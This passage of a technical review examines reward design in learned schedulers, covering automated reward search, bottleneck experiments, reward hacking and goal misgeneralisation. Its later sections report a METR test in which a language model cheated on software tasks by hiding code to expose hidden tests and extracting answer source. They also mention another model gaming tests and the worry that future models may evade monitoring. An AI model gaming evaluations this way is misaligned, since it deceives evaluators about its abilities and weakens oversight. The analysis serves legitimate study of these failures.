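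*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 published methods of this kind in one program and compares six of them on simulated robot tasks, with the same amount of policy training for each. In one round of a method called Eureka, a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight were valid programs, but the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the others were hard to tell apart.

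Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers suggest this happened because most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. If a scheduler's policy doesn't respond to its reward weights, a language model that keeps editing them will do no better than a person.

They also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

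- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by success at the task
- showing the model the last four rounds of the search

They then improved one method by trial and error, testing 24 configurations on four tasks. The improved method and a close variant took the top two places across all 21 tasks. This suggests simple choices are a good place to start, although none of the tasks involved scheduling.

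Searching for a reward is slow because each candidate requires training a policy. A full search in these experiments trained 40 policies, which would take about two days with RLScheduler and 18 days with the car-park scheduler.

Some of the apparent improvement will also be luck. Suppose a designer tries 40 rewards that are all equally good, with one seed each, and the mean wait varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The best of the 40 will look about 8.6 minutes better than average. The designer therefore needs to retrain with the winning reward on new seeds and test the resulting policies on traces not used in the search.

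A search also depends entirely on F. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated how fully they had completed each task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.26 on tasks with humanoid robots. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the fault lay in the measure, the researchers hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's arm scored well while pressing with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

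Schedulers have an advantage here, because waits, energy use and missed deadlines are easier to log than the quality of a robot's walk. But an accurate log can still omit something important. If F is average completion time, the search may select a reward that starves a few large jobs, as Decima did before its designers changed how training episodes ended. Automated search therefore moves the specification problem from R to F. That is still progress, because F only has to score finished schedules and needn't be easy to learn from. It can include the longest wait of any user, performance in the worst hour of the day and an operator's opinion of a sample of schedules. Someone should also inspect the winning policy for problems that F doesn't measure.

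### Learning less

A large learned policy can ignore a reward term in many ways, so another repair is to leave most of the scheduling to conventional software. Kubernetes first rules out the machines that can't run a program, then scores each remaining machine on several measures, such as how full it is and how quickly it can fetch the necessary data. It places the program on the machine with the highest weighted total.

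*Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning only to choose the weights on these scores. Unlike reward weights, these weights act directly on each placement, and changing them takes effect without retraining. Suppose one machine scores 8 for being nearly full and 3 for access to data, and another scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, the second machine wins by 12 to 11. If the weight on fullness is doubled, the first wins by 19 to 17. An operator can follow this calculation and restore the old weights if something goes wrong.

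The learned policy tries several sets of weights on a cluster and sees the result of each before choosing the next. At the end, its reward is the percentage by which the best result improves on the result with the default weights. Because this is a percentage, a cluster with slow jobs doesn't dominate training. The reward contains no weights because there is only one metric to improve.

Asenov and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of a serverless system, which runs small functions on demand. The scheduler had eight scoring functions. They trained the policy on three types of cluster with 30 to 180 machines and tested it on eight types with 200 to 400 machines. The tests included some workloads the policy had not seen. On average, performance was 33% better than with fixed weights and 12% better than with the best other tuning method they tried. The 12% is the fairer measure of what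 reinforcement learning added, because the other method also achieved much of the 33% gain.

The reward counts only the best attempt, so bad attempts don't lower it. That suits a simulator, but on a live cluster every attempt affects users. The method is also limited to schedules that some combination of the eight scores can produce. If none of the scores measures energy, for example, no choice of weights will make the scheduler account for it directly.

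The policy can also set priorities and leave placement to an exact solver. It assigns each waiting job a priority, and the solver finds the placement with the highest total priority that satisfies memory limits, machine types and other firm rules, so the reward needs no penalties for breaking them. However, running the solver adds time to every decision. A small change in priority also often leaves the best placement unchanged, so the policy may get little information about which way to adjust its priorities. Large random variations in priority early in training can help.

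### Choosing a repair

The table pairs the causes from the previous two sections with repairs. When the weights can't affect the best schedule, the first decision is whether anything needs repairing.

| Cause of the weak response | Repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One schedule is best over a wide range of weights | Keep it if it is acceptable; otherwise set a limit on the outcome | Training may swing between two policies |
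| No weights favour the compromise the operator wants | Filter candidates by priority and tolerance, or alternate between two policies | The compromise must be among the candidates; alternating makes service uneven |
| The order of jobs can't change the term | Drop the term, or let the scheduler change speed, idle or interrupt jobs | More actions make training harder |
| The objectives agree about the best schedule | Keep the simpler term | They may conflict under a different workload |
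| Load is too light for scheduling to matter | Calibrate and test on busy periods | The weights will still have little effect at quiet times |
| A mask or fixed rule makes most decisions | Loosen the rule in simulation and repeat the sweep | The rule may be there for safety |
| Doing nothing scores best | Recalibrate against trivial policies, or set a minimum amount of completed work | An impossible minimum sends the multiplier upwards |
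| One term pulls too weakly | Divide each term by a fixed range, or limit each objective's influence | Noise in the weak term grows too |
| Clipping has flattened the term | Extend the slope, or put a limit on the unclipped quantity | Extreme values can destabilise training |
| The penalty arrives late | Apply it at the time of the decision | Outside simulation this requires a prediction |
| Discounting has shrunk the penalty | Raise γ or train on the average reward | Training becomes noisier or needs more tuning |
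| The policy settled on a simple rule early | Start from a good hand-written rule, or learn only the scoring weights | The result may stay close to the starting rule |
| A heavy penalty stopped exploration | Raise the penalty gradually, or use a multiplier that starts near zero | The policy breaks the limit early in training |
| The observations leave out the trade-off | Add the missing quantity | The live system must be able to measure it |
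| A preference-conditioned policy ignores its weights | Clip each objective separately and penalise identical behaviour | The policy may respond in the wrong direction |

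## How much of the difficulty in learned scheduling comes from the reward

Some researchers call reward design a main bottleneck in learned scheduling. If they are right, a designer should start with the repairs in the previous section. The published experiments don't settle the question. They show large differences between schedulers that share the same reward, but they rarely change the reward alone, so they can't show how its effect compares with the effects of other design choices.

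### The case for blaming the reward

Operators have many goals and change them often, and an ordinary learned scheduler must be retrained and retested for each new set of weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of learned control in radio networks, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) call reward design "often one of the most application-specific aspects" of setting up the problem. The rewards in their table of ten uses range from successful handovers between cells to resilience against attacks. Stronger evidence comes from robotics, where the eight button-pressing rewards in the previous section led to success rates from 0% to 89% with the same training method.

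*MLREF* (2026), which is about reusing parts of rewards written by language models, goes further and claims that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned".

But the ten uses in the survey also differ in what the policy observes and what it can do, so the reward isn't the only part that needs fresh work each time. A part can also take a lot of work without limiting the result. And *MLREF*'s claim contradicts its own definitions, under which the learned policy depends on the environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward.

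### Measuring a bottleneck

In those definitions, the trained policy is A(E, R), which is the previous section's A(R) with the environment E added. E includes the states, the actions and how one state leads to the next, and F again scores the finished policy. We can then compare two gains:

gain from a better reward = F(A(E, R′)) − F(A(E, R))

gain from a better environment = F(A(E′, R)) − F(A(E, R))

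The primes mark improved versions. E′ might add an observation, offer different actions or simulate the machines more realistically. A third formula, with A′ in place of A, gives the gain from a better algorithm. The reward is the bottleneck if improving it brings clearly the largest gain for similar effort. F has to be the same throughout, and the precautions for a retraining sweep apply here too.

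These formulas don't include the baseline, the hand-written rule that the learned scheduler is compared with. A better baseline makes the learned scheduler look worse without changing it. For example, a learned scheduler that costs $100 a day saves $20 compared with an untuned rule that costs $120, but it costs $10 more than the same rule if tuning brings the rule's cost down to $90.

### Six algorithms with one reward

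Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, kept the reward fixed and varied the algorithm. Their simulator runs a service on Kubernetes, and every 15 seconds the policy adds or removes up to two replicas (copies of the service), keeping between 1 and 10. It observes processor use, memory, request rate, latency, error rate and the number of replicas. The reward at each step is

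r = −(0.01 × replicas + 1.0 × [SLO violated])

where the bracket is 1 if the service breaks its SLO and 0 otherwise. The SLO requires 95% of requests to finish within 500 milliseconds and fewer than 5% to fail.

They trained six algorithms with five seeds each, for 50,000 steps, on a load that drifted randomly between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They tested all 30 policies on six load patterns, for one simulated hour each. The baseline was the standard Kubernetes autoscaler (HPA), which multiplies the current number of replicas by the ratio of processor use to a 70% target, then rounds up. For example, it scales four replicas at 90% processor use to six.

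The table compares HPA with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), using averages over the five seeds.

| Load | PPO's cost relative to HPA | SAC's cost relative to HPA | HPA violations | PPO violations | SAC violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +41% | +64% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | +36% | +60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | +18% | +30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random drift (used in training) | +13% | +28% | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
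| Bursts | +24% | +48% | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden spike | +43% | +86% | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

HPA had the lowest cost on every load, apart from the DDPG algorithm. DDPG cost less because it settled on a single replica with all five seeds, but it broke the SLO far too often to be usable. The learned policies had a clear advantage only in SLO compliance under bursts, though SAC also did well on the drifting load. HPA had fewer violations on average on the sudden spike, although the abstract reports an advantage there for the best of the learned policies.

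The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. On the steadily rising load, PPO had no violations, while DDPG's figure was 989. That can't be a count of steps, because each test had only 240, so the scale of the violation figures is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues attribute DDPG's result to a mismatch between its continuous output and the five changes in replicas the simulator allows, which means a small change in the output usually has no effect. But SAC used the same conversion and did well, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that 50,000 steps may have been too few.

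The simulator also suits HPA unusually well. Processor use and latency both depend only on the number of requests per replica, so a rule based on processor use has almost all the information it needs. On a real service, a slow database could raise latency while processor use stayed low.

### Whether another reward would have changed the result

On the constant, periodic and steadily rising loads, HPA met the SLO throughout with fewer replicas than PPO or SAC. It therefore scored higher on the reward used to train PPO and SAC, and would have with any positive weights. The reward ranked the schedules correctly, but training didn't find one as good as HPA's.

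A different reward might still have made the better schedule easier to find. Removing one unnecessary replica improves the reward by 0.01 per step, while one violation lowers it by 1, so the noise from violations could easily hide the saving. The violation penalty is also all or nothing. There is no penalty at 499 milliseconds of latency and the full penalty at 501, so the penalty gives the policy no signal that latency is approaching the limit. A larger cost weight or a gradual latency penalty might have helped, but Zhang and colleagues used the same reward throughout.

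The reward weights are a good explanation for PPO's higher cost under bursts. DDPG ran a single replica, so its cost implies that HPA averaged about 2.3 replicas and PPO about 2.8. Over 240 steps, PPO's extra half a replica lowers its reward by about 1.3 points. If the violation figures count steps, PPO also avoided about 16 points of violation penalties, so the extra capacity gave it a higher reward overall. With a violation weight below about 0.08, the extra capacity would reduce the reward instead. An operator who cares more about cost could try retraining with a weight that low.

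Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "baseline calibration, reward engineering, and realistic evaluation protocols". Their results are good evidence that calibrated baselines and varied test loads matter. They don't show how much reward engineering would help, because every experiment used the same reward.

### Changing only the comparator

In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) retested DeepRM, Decima and a 2019 autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues. Each of the nine predictions they registered in advance was that a learned scheduler would lose to a simpler rule when measurements arrived late, the workload changed or someone tampered with the observations. Seven predictions failed, which seems to favour the learned schedulers.

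The learned autoscaler had its largest advantage when its measurements were 10 seconds old, beating the threshold rule supplied with its simulator by an average of 965 cost units over 30 stretches of workload. Khilji and colleagues then replaced that rule with an equivalent of HPA, keeping the learned autoscaler, workload, delay and cost formula the same, and the advantage fell to 23 units. The original rule had reacted to outdated readings by swinging between the minimum and maximum number of replicas. The HPA equivalent stayed stable because it ignores small deviations from its target and looks back over five minutes before removing replicas.

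In the other three conditions, the HPA equivalent had a lower cost than the learned autoscaler, by 32 units with normal measurements, 52 when some requests took much longer than usual, and 37 when the observations were corrupted. The result under delay also depended on the settings. Across eight configurations, the learned autoscaler's cost was never more than 62 units lower than the HPA equivalent's, and it was higher whenever the target for processor use was 60% or more.

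The result also depended on whether the autoscaler kept learning during the test, as it normally does. Under delay, it beat the original threshold rule by 965 units when it kept learning, but lost by 234 when Khilji and colleagues froze it after training.

Results for the other two systems were mixed. Part of DeepRM's advantage under delay came from how the test handled outdated decisions, which left the competing rule doing nothing in 69% of steps. Handling those decisions differently cut the advantage by 63%. But in all four conditions, Decima beat a stronger rule than the one supplied with its simulator, so comparing against a stronger rule doesn't always erase the benefit of learning.

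Some evidence suggests that the autoscaler's reward could be better. Its cost formula gives SLO compliance a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and reconfigurations 0.01. With normal measurements, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 reconfigurations per stretch of workload, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. Raising the reconfiguration weight to 0.30 widened the threshold rule's lead from 99 to 487 units, though this test appears to have rescored the results without retraining the autoscaler. No winner changed at any of the weights tested.

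### An early study of the other design choices

Cunha and Chaimowicz (2021), in *On the impact of MDP design for Reinforcement Learning agents*, changed several parts of a DeepRM-style scheduler and trained it with PPO. They first replaced its image of the cluster and queue with a short list of numbers, which cut the network from as many as 1.8 million parameters to about 24,000. They then ran the policy only when it could start a job. Finally, they changed the reward to penalise only the waiting jobs the policy could choose from, instead of every job in the system.

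Across the ten scenarios with detailed results, average slowdown with all three changes was significantly lower than with the original design in five and significantly higher in one. Because the changes were cumulative, the last step could have isolated the effect of the reward, but the significance tests compare only the full set of changes with the original. The gains could therefore have come mostly from the changes to the observations or to the timing of decisions.

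The new reward also has a possible loophole. As in DeepRM, shorter jobs have larger penalties, and the policy can choose from only ten jobs at a time. If long jobs fill those ten places, short jobs stay outside and add nothing to the total penalty. Cunha and Chaimowicz don't report that any policy exploited this loophole.

One policy, trained for a cluster with 64 processors, also beat policies trained for other clusters in 80% of the scenarios. Those other training runs had therefore missed better policies, but the cause could have been the reward, the observations or something else.

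### Objectives that simple rules solve

No improvement to the reward can make a learned scheduler beat a simple rule that is already optimal. Siboni (2026) encountered this limit in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* while testing a correction to PPO. The correction reweights reused batches of experience because the updated policy would no longer visit the same states as the policy that gathered them. In an appendix, Siboni looked for scheduling rewards for which keeping the correction on throughout training would help.

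The first candidate was finishing jobs on time on a single machine, which Jackson's rule solves by running the job with the earliest deadline first. Suppose all the jobs are waiting at the start and some order finishes every one on time. If a job with a later deadline runs just before one with an earlier deadline, swapping them can't make either late, because the delayed job now finishes when the other one used to, which was before both deadlines. Repeating such swaps puts the jobs in deadline order and keeps them all on time.

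In a two-machine problem, the policy could see which jobs were critical and apply a simple priority rule. Hiding that information didn't make the correction useful. Requiring every job to be on time didn't either, because success became so rare that both versions of PPO had little to learn from. These were small problems, and Siboni was comparing two versions of PPO, so the results don't show that simple rules generally solve realistic scheduling problems.

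In another of Siboni's experiments, the reward itself limited what a policy could learn. The scheduler had to place ten jobs on five machines, and the reward was 1 if the last job finished by a deadline and 0 otherwise. With a loose deadline, an untrained policy already succeeded 75% of the time. Training levelled off within about 30 rounds, while schedules were still about 35% longer than the best possible, because finishing earlier earned no extra reward. With a tight deadline and the same aggressive training settings, the policies were on time in only 5% to 15% of cases, so they rarely received a reward to learn from.

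But those training settings mattered too. Siboni had raised the learning rate, loosened or removed PPO's clipping and reused each batch more often, which cut PPO's on-time rate from 96% to between 5% and 11%. In a harder problem with seven machines and the tightest deadline, changing the algorithm raised the on-time rate. Ordinary PPO finished training with 79% of schedules on time, while a version that reused data heavily early in training, with the correction, reached 96% on the same reward. Siboni made this comparison after seeing the results, and heavy reuse without the correction also finished above ordinary PPO, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

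### How the limits interact

Someone who considers the reward the bottleneck could fairly reply that these experiments tested other improvements with a poor reward, and that a better reward might have made those improvements more valuable. Other improvements might also make a better reward more valuable. Suppose electricity prices vary by the hour, and a scheduler ignores them because its reward contains no electricity cost and its observations contain no prices. The designer can add the cost to the reward, the prices to the observations, or both.

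| Daily electricity cost | Prices hidden | Prices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without electricity cost | $100 | $100 |
| Reward with electricity cost | $98 | $80 |

Changing the reward saves $2 if prices are hidden and $20 if they are visible. Showing the prices saves nothing with the old reward and $18 with the new one. A designer who makes only one of these changes will conclude that it hardly matters. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be made attributes $11 of the $20 saving to the reward and $9 to showing the prices, but that split wouldn't help the designer much, because $18 of the saving requires both changes.

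In the data-centre experiments described earlier, emission cuts also depended on the learning method, ranging from 1% to 19%. So a reported gain from a new reward applies to the observations, actions and algorithm used to measure it.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Training schedulers with every combination of old and improved parts would directly test how much of the difficulty comes from the reward. With two versions each of the reward, observations, actions, simulator and algorithm, there are 32 combinations. Five seeds each would take 160 training runs, or just over a week on one processor at RLScheduler's 1.1 hours per run. Detecting small differences would take more seeds, but improving a true bottleneck should make a large difference.

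Nobody appears to have tested every combination of reward, actions, time between decisions and network architecture for a scheduler and compared the results with a well-tuned standard rule. The closest attempt may be PandORA, a study of learned controllers for radio networks, which varied all four together, according to Lu and colleagues.

Some smaller comparisons also seem to be missing:

- The autoscaling benchmark needs retraining with several violation weights, alongside HPA with several targets for processor use. Lowering HPA's target from 70% to about 56% would use roughly as many replicas as PPO did under bursts, and it might avoid as many violations.
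- Someone could retrain the 2019 autoscaler with a larger weight on reconfigurations and test it against the HPA equivalent again.
- The 2021 study needs a version that changes only the reward and keeps the original observations and decision times.

There also seems to be no record of how designers divide their time among rewards, observations, simulators and baselines, so even the weaker claim that reward design takes the most effort is based on designers' impressions.

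## How to check which objective a trained scheduler pursues

A scheduler can perform badly because its reward leaves out something the designer cares about, because training didn't find a policy that maximises the reward, or because the policy learned a rule that matched the reward only on the training workloads. The schedules may look equally poor in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. A better reward won't help if training failed to maximise the old one, and training longer on a bad reward can make the schedule worse.

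### Three failures and an example of each

The reward for *SCALE*, the scheduler for AI-agent workflows from the first section, omits waiting time. Its designers want short response times, which include waiting because they are measured from a workflow's arrival to the completion of each of its tasks. But the main term of the reward is exp(−t), where t is only the task's execution time on the chosen server.

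A typical task takes 2.5 seconds on a large server and 5 seconds on a medium one, so this term is 0.082 for the large server and 0.007 for the medium one. The policy can pick a large server even when all of them are busy. The simulator treats that as an invalid action, subtracts 0.001 from the reward and moves the clock forward one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, and considering this task alone, the policy can take up to 53 invalid actions in a row and still earn more from the large server than from using a free medium one immediately. Waiting this way raises the task's reward but may lengthen its response time.

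A second problem is that the clock advances only on invalid actions, because placing a task takes no simulated time. Over the same number of decisions, a policy that takes more invalid actions sees more workflows arrive and can finish more tasks. Rewarding or ranking schedulers by completed tasks could therefore favor invalid actions. SCALE's designers point out that this inflates the count of completed tasks, and they choose average response time as their main metric. But they still credit SCALE with completing the most tasks, 8.37 per episode against 4.03 for standard PPO. PPO's average response time was slightly shorter (4.37 seconds against 4.58), though the two aren't fully comparable because each average covers only the tasks that the policy finished.

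*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a common source of errors like these. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. SCALE's communication penalty is an example. Moving data between servers doesn't delay tasks in the simulator, and the penalty is there only to encourage the policy to keep related tasks together. Its weight is 0.1, so a transfer above about three quarters of the reference maximum loses more reward than the 0.075 that a large server gains over a medium one. The policy would then earn more reward by running the task on a medium server that already holds the data, even though this doubles the execution time and saves no time elsewhere in the simulator. On a real cluster, where transfers do take time, the same penalty might be useful.

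SCALE's experiments also contain a training shortfall, meaning that some policies reached a much lower reward than others trained on the same reward function. By the end of training, soft actor-critic had reached a reward of about 0.6, PPO about 0.94, and a version of SCALE without its extra regularisation more than 1.1. The higher reward did not bring faster responses. The average response time was 4.50 seconds for soft actor-critic and 4.65 seconds for the SCALE version, a difference that could easily be chance with one training seed each. Fixing soft actor-critic's training shortfall would have been of little use to an operator until someone fixed the reward function.

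The remaining failure could arise on a machine that receives jobs in pairs, one urgent and one routine. The reward subtracts 10 points for each minute an urgent job waits and 1 point for each minute a routine job waits. In the training data, urgent jobs always take 2 minutes and routine jobs always take 10. Running the urgent job first loses 2 points, and running it second loses 100. A policy that ignores urgency and always runs the shorter job first therefore gets the best possible score on this data.

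Then a new customer arrives whose urgent jobs take 10 minutes and whose routine ones take 2. Running the urgent job first is still best, and loses 10 points. The policy runs the routine job first and loses 20. The reward was right and the policy maximised it in training, but it had learned to run shorter jobs first.

The designer can often tell these failures apart by scoring the policy on the stated reward and on what the operator wants, each on both training workloads and new ones.

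| Failure | Stated reward, training workloads | Operator's measure, training workloads | New workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves something out | High | Poor | Usually poor on the operator's measure |
| Training falls short | Lower than a hand-written rule or another policy | Varies | Varies |
| The policy learned a different objective | High | Good | Poor on both, with consistent decisions |

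A scheduler can have more than one of these problems, as SCALE's experiments show.

### Reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers reward in place of what they want. In an early example of reward hacking, a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect its shaping bonus.

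Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. This condition is so demanding that a 10% error in one weight can violate it. Suppose an operator cares equally about a minute of waiting and a kilowatt-hour, but the reward gives waiting a weight of 1 and energy a weight of 0.9. If a new schedule cuts waiting by 10 minutes and uses 10.5 kWh more, the reward rises by 10 − 9.45 = 0.55, but the operator is worse off by 0.5.

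Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that don't rank every policy in the same order can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This follows because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two rewards agree about every change in these frequencies, some small adjustment to the action probabilities will raise one return and lower the other. They also show that dropping terms from the reward is usually not a safe way to avoid this. However, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones.

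By that standard almost every scheduling reward is hackable, so it doesn't help much in deciding which ones to worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did:

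J(π*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the expected true return, π* is the policy that is best for the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy. For a scheduler, the reference could be the hand-written rule already in use. In the energy example, the 10% error would count as hacking only if it left the operator worse off than that rule does.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, the reward it repairs with feedback is no longer hackable. This means the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. Training may still fail to find that policy, and the reference policy itself may be poor.

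The definition of success can greatly affect an evaluation, as a recent test of a language-model agent shows. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In some tasks it hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

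| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

These estimates come from the same set of runs, and METR considers none of them robust. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions.)

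The result shows that a score can change by a factor of more than 20 when the evaluator changes the rule for a disputed success. It isn't direct evidence that a bad reward caused the cheating, because it doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol's training rewarded. Schedulers have disputed successes too, such as when one rejects a job before its deadline. The evaluator could count that job as a missed deadline, leave it out, or even count it as handled on time, and a policy that rejects many jobs would look very different under each rule.

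### Goal misgeneralisation

The failure with the urgent jobs is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its reward was for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained player still ran skilfully to the end of the level and missed the coin. Reaching the end had always coincided with getting the coin during training, and appeared to be easier to learn.

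More varied training reduced the problem. The researchers trained several players, varying how often the coin was placed at random, and players that saw random placement more often were more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the players went on to find coins anywhere in the level. A scheduler's designer might likewise not need to include every kind of urgent job in training. Adding some urgent jobs that take 5 or 10 minutes could be enough to break the link between urgency and length, though the 20% figure may not carry over from a video game.

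The clearest case among the schedulers discussed earlier is Decima, which learned to put off large jobs until the training episode ended. It's debatable whether this is goal misgeneralisation. The policy earned its training reward and then starved those jobs in continuous operation, but the training return left out penalties after the end of the episode, so the reward could equally be at fault. Ending training episodes at random times is a sensible fix under either explanation.

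A scheduler can also perform poorly in new conditions without having learned the wrong objective. Suppose the scheduler for urgent and routine jobs faces 40 new pairs. If it picks the shorter job 38 times, it is consistently following the wrong rule. If it picks the shorter job 21 times, it probably has no consistent response to jobs unlike those in its training data. More varied training is a reasonable first fix in both cases, but only the consistent scheduler has learned an objective that someone can name and test for.

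### Why behaviour doesn't settle the objective

In the training data, running the urgent job first makes the routine job wait 2 minutes, while running it second makes the urgent job wait 10. The urgent job should therefore go first whenever the weight on its waiting time is above 0.2. The stated weight is 10, but a weight of 1 or 100 would have led to the same schedule, as would a reward that ignored urgency and penalised average waiting time. Someone with unlimited records of the policy's decisions on these workloads couldn't tell which of these rewards it was trained on.

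*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* studies how precisely data can identify a reward when an algorithm infers it from sources such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between sequences of actions. Often several rewards fit the data equally well, even with infinitely many examples, so the data only narrow the reward down to a set. Inferring a trained scheduler's objective from its behavior is the same kind of problem, with the scheduler as the expert. It is harder in one respect, because a trained scheduler may not be optimal for any simple reward.

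If a designer retrains the scheduler with urgency weights from 1 to 100 and the schedule doesn't change, that alone is no evidence of a hidden goal, because the best schedule didn't change either. Similarly, one policy in the earlier waiting-and-energy example stayed best over an eightfold range of weights. Even when the best schedule does change, a training problem such as clipping or an early loss of exploration can keep the scheduler from changing its own.

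Good behaviour is also weak evidence that the policy learned the stated weights. The scheduler that sorted by length had a perfect record until the new customer arrived. METR makes a related point about language models. It considers the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it shows that OpenAI's monitoring can catch such behaviour, and it says that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying because it might have learned to avoid detection. A small scheduling network is very unlikely to avoid detection deliberately, but a designer who keeps adjusting a scheduler until it passes a fixed set of tests can similarly end up with good test results and no idea how the policy behaves elsewhere.

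When several policies earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one training produces. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends to reinforcement learning a theory in which learning trades accuracy against complexity. The theory predicts that learning starts from simple policies, which would favour a rule based on one input over an equally successful rule based on several. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, so it can't predict what PPO will do with a particular network. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises the starting point. Strategies that the policy already tries early on get more practice, and training can settle on them for that reason. A scheduler that began by imitating shortest-job-first might therefore keep sorting jobs by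 length, even if another rule was equally good.

### Is reward what a trained policy optimises?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is usually wrong to say, as people often do, that a reinforcement-learning policy "tries to maximise its reward". The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. It argues that training generally won't produce such agents, and a later note restricts this claim to policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

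Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a can. The training update strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't computing anything about the reward signal, the update can't strengthen such a computation. Turner therefore argues that reward is better understood as a signal that shapes the network than as a statement of how good each outcome is.

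Turner argues that training that selects for policies with high reward need not produce policies that aim for reward, because it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets its reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people whose main aim is genetic fitness. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions fail in realistic settings, because an agent that tried every action, including the dangerous ones, would soon destroy itself.

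Some of the critics' disagreement with the essay is about words. One commenter suggests that reward can be the target of the training algorithm without being the target of the resulting policy. Few people on either side deny that a policy-gradient update pushes expected reward up.

A stronger objection is that, in almost any real training environment, maximizing reward sometimes differs from completing the task. A policy that reasons about how to score well would then outscore one that only does the task, and training would favour it over time. Turner replies that this can happen only if the policy starts to reason about reward, and that by then it may already have other aims.

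*Physics of RL* (2026) turns that disagreement into a simple mathematical model. Each training attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both approaches can improve with practice. In a single environment, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts with a large enough advantage in skill or improves fast enough to catch up. With many environments, it can also dominate because it transfers between them, while skills specific to each environment have to develop separately. In the simulations, the rarer such reasoning was at the start, the more varied the environments had to be before it dominated. These results depend on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic, such as no transfer of skill between the two approaches. No experiment on a real model has tested the results yet.

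Another objection is that the argument may not apply to many reinforcement-learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of them, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad. The clearest case is a system that searches through possible futures at decision time and ranks them by an explicit reward. A scheduler that simulated the next hour under several plans and picked the one with the lowest weighted penalty would literally be optimising that penalty, and changing a weight would change its decisions without retraining.

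Olli Järviniemi reviewed Turner's essay favourably, withdrew the review and then reinstated it. Järviniemi now thinks that it isn't true by definition that trained models optimise reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and counts the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of gaming software tests as a real example. But a model that writes code to satisfy the tests instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to do well, which doesn't show that it values the reward signal itself.

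Turner's description fits most of the schedulers discussed so far well. DeepRM's small network, for example, receives no input that represents the reward, and the reward formula is not used after training. It is pointless to ask whether such a network wants its reward, but a tester can partly determine by experiment what its learned rule will do with unfamiliar jobs. The debate matters more for schedulers built on language models, which may already be able to reason about how someone will score them.

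### Workloads on which the candidates disagree

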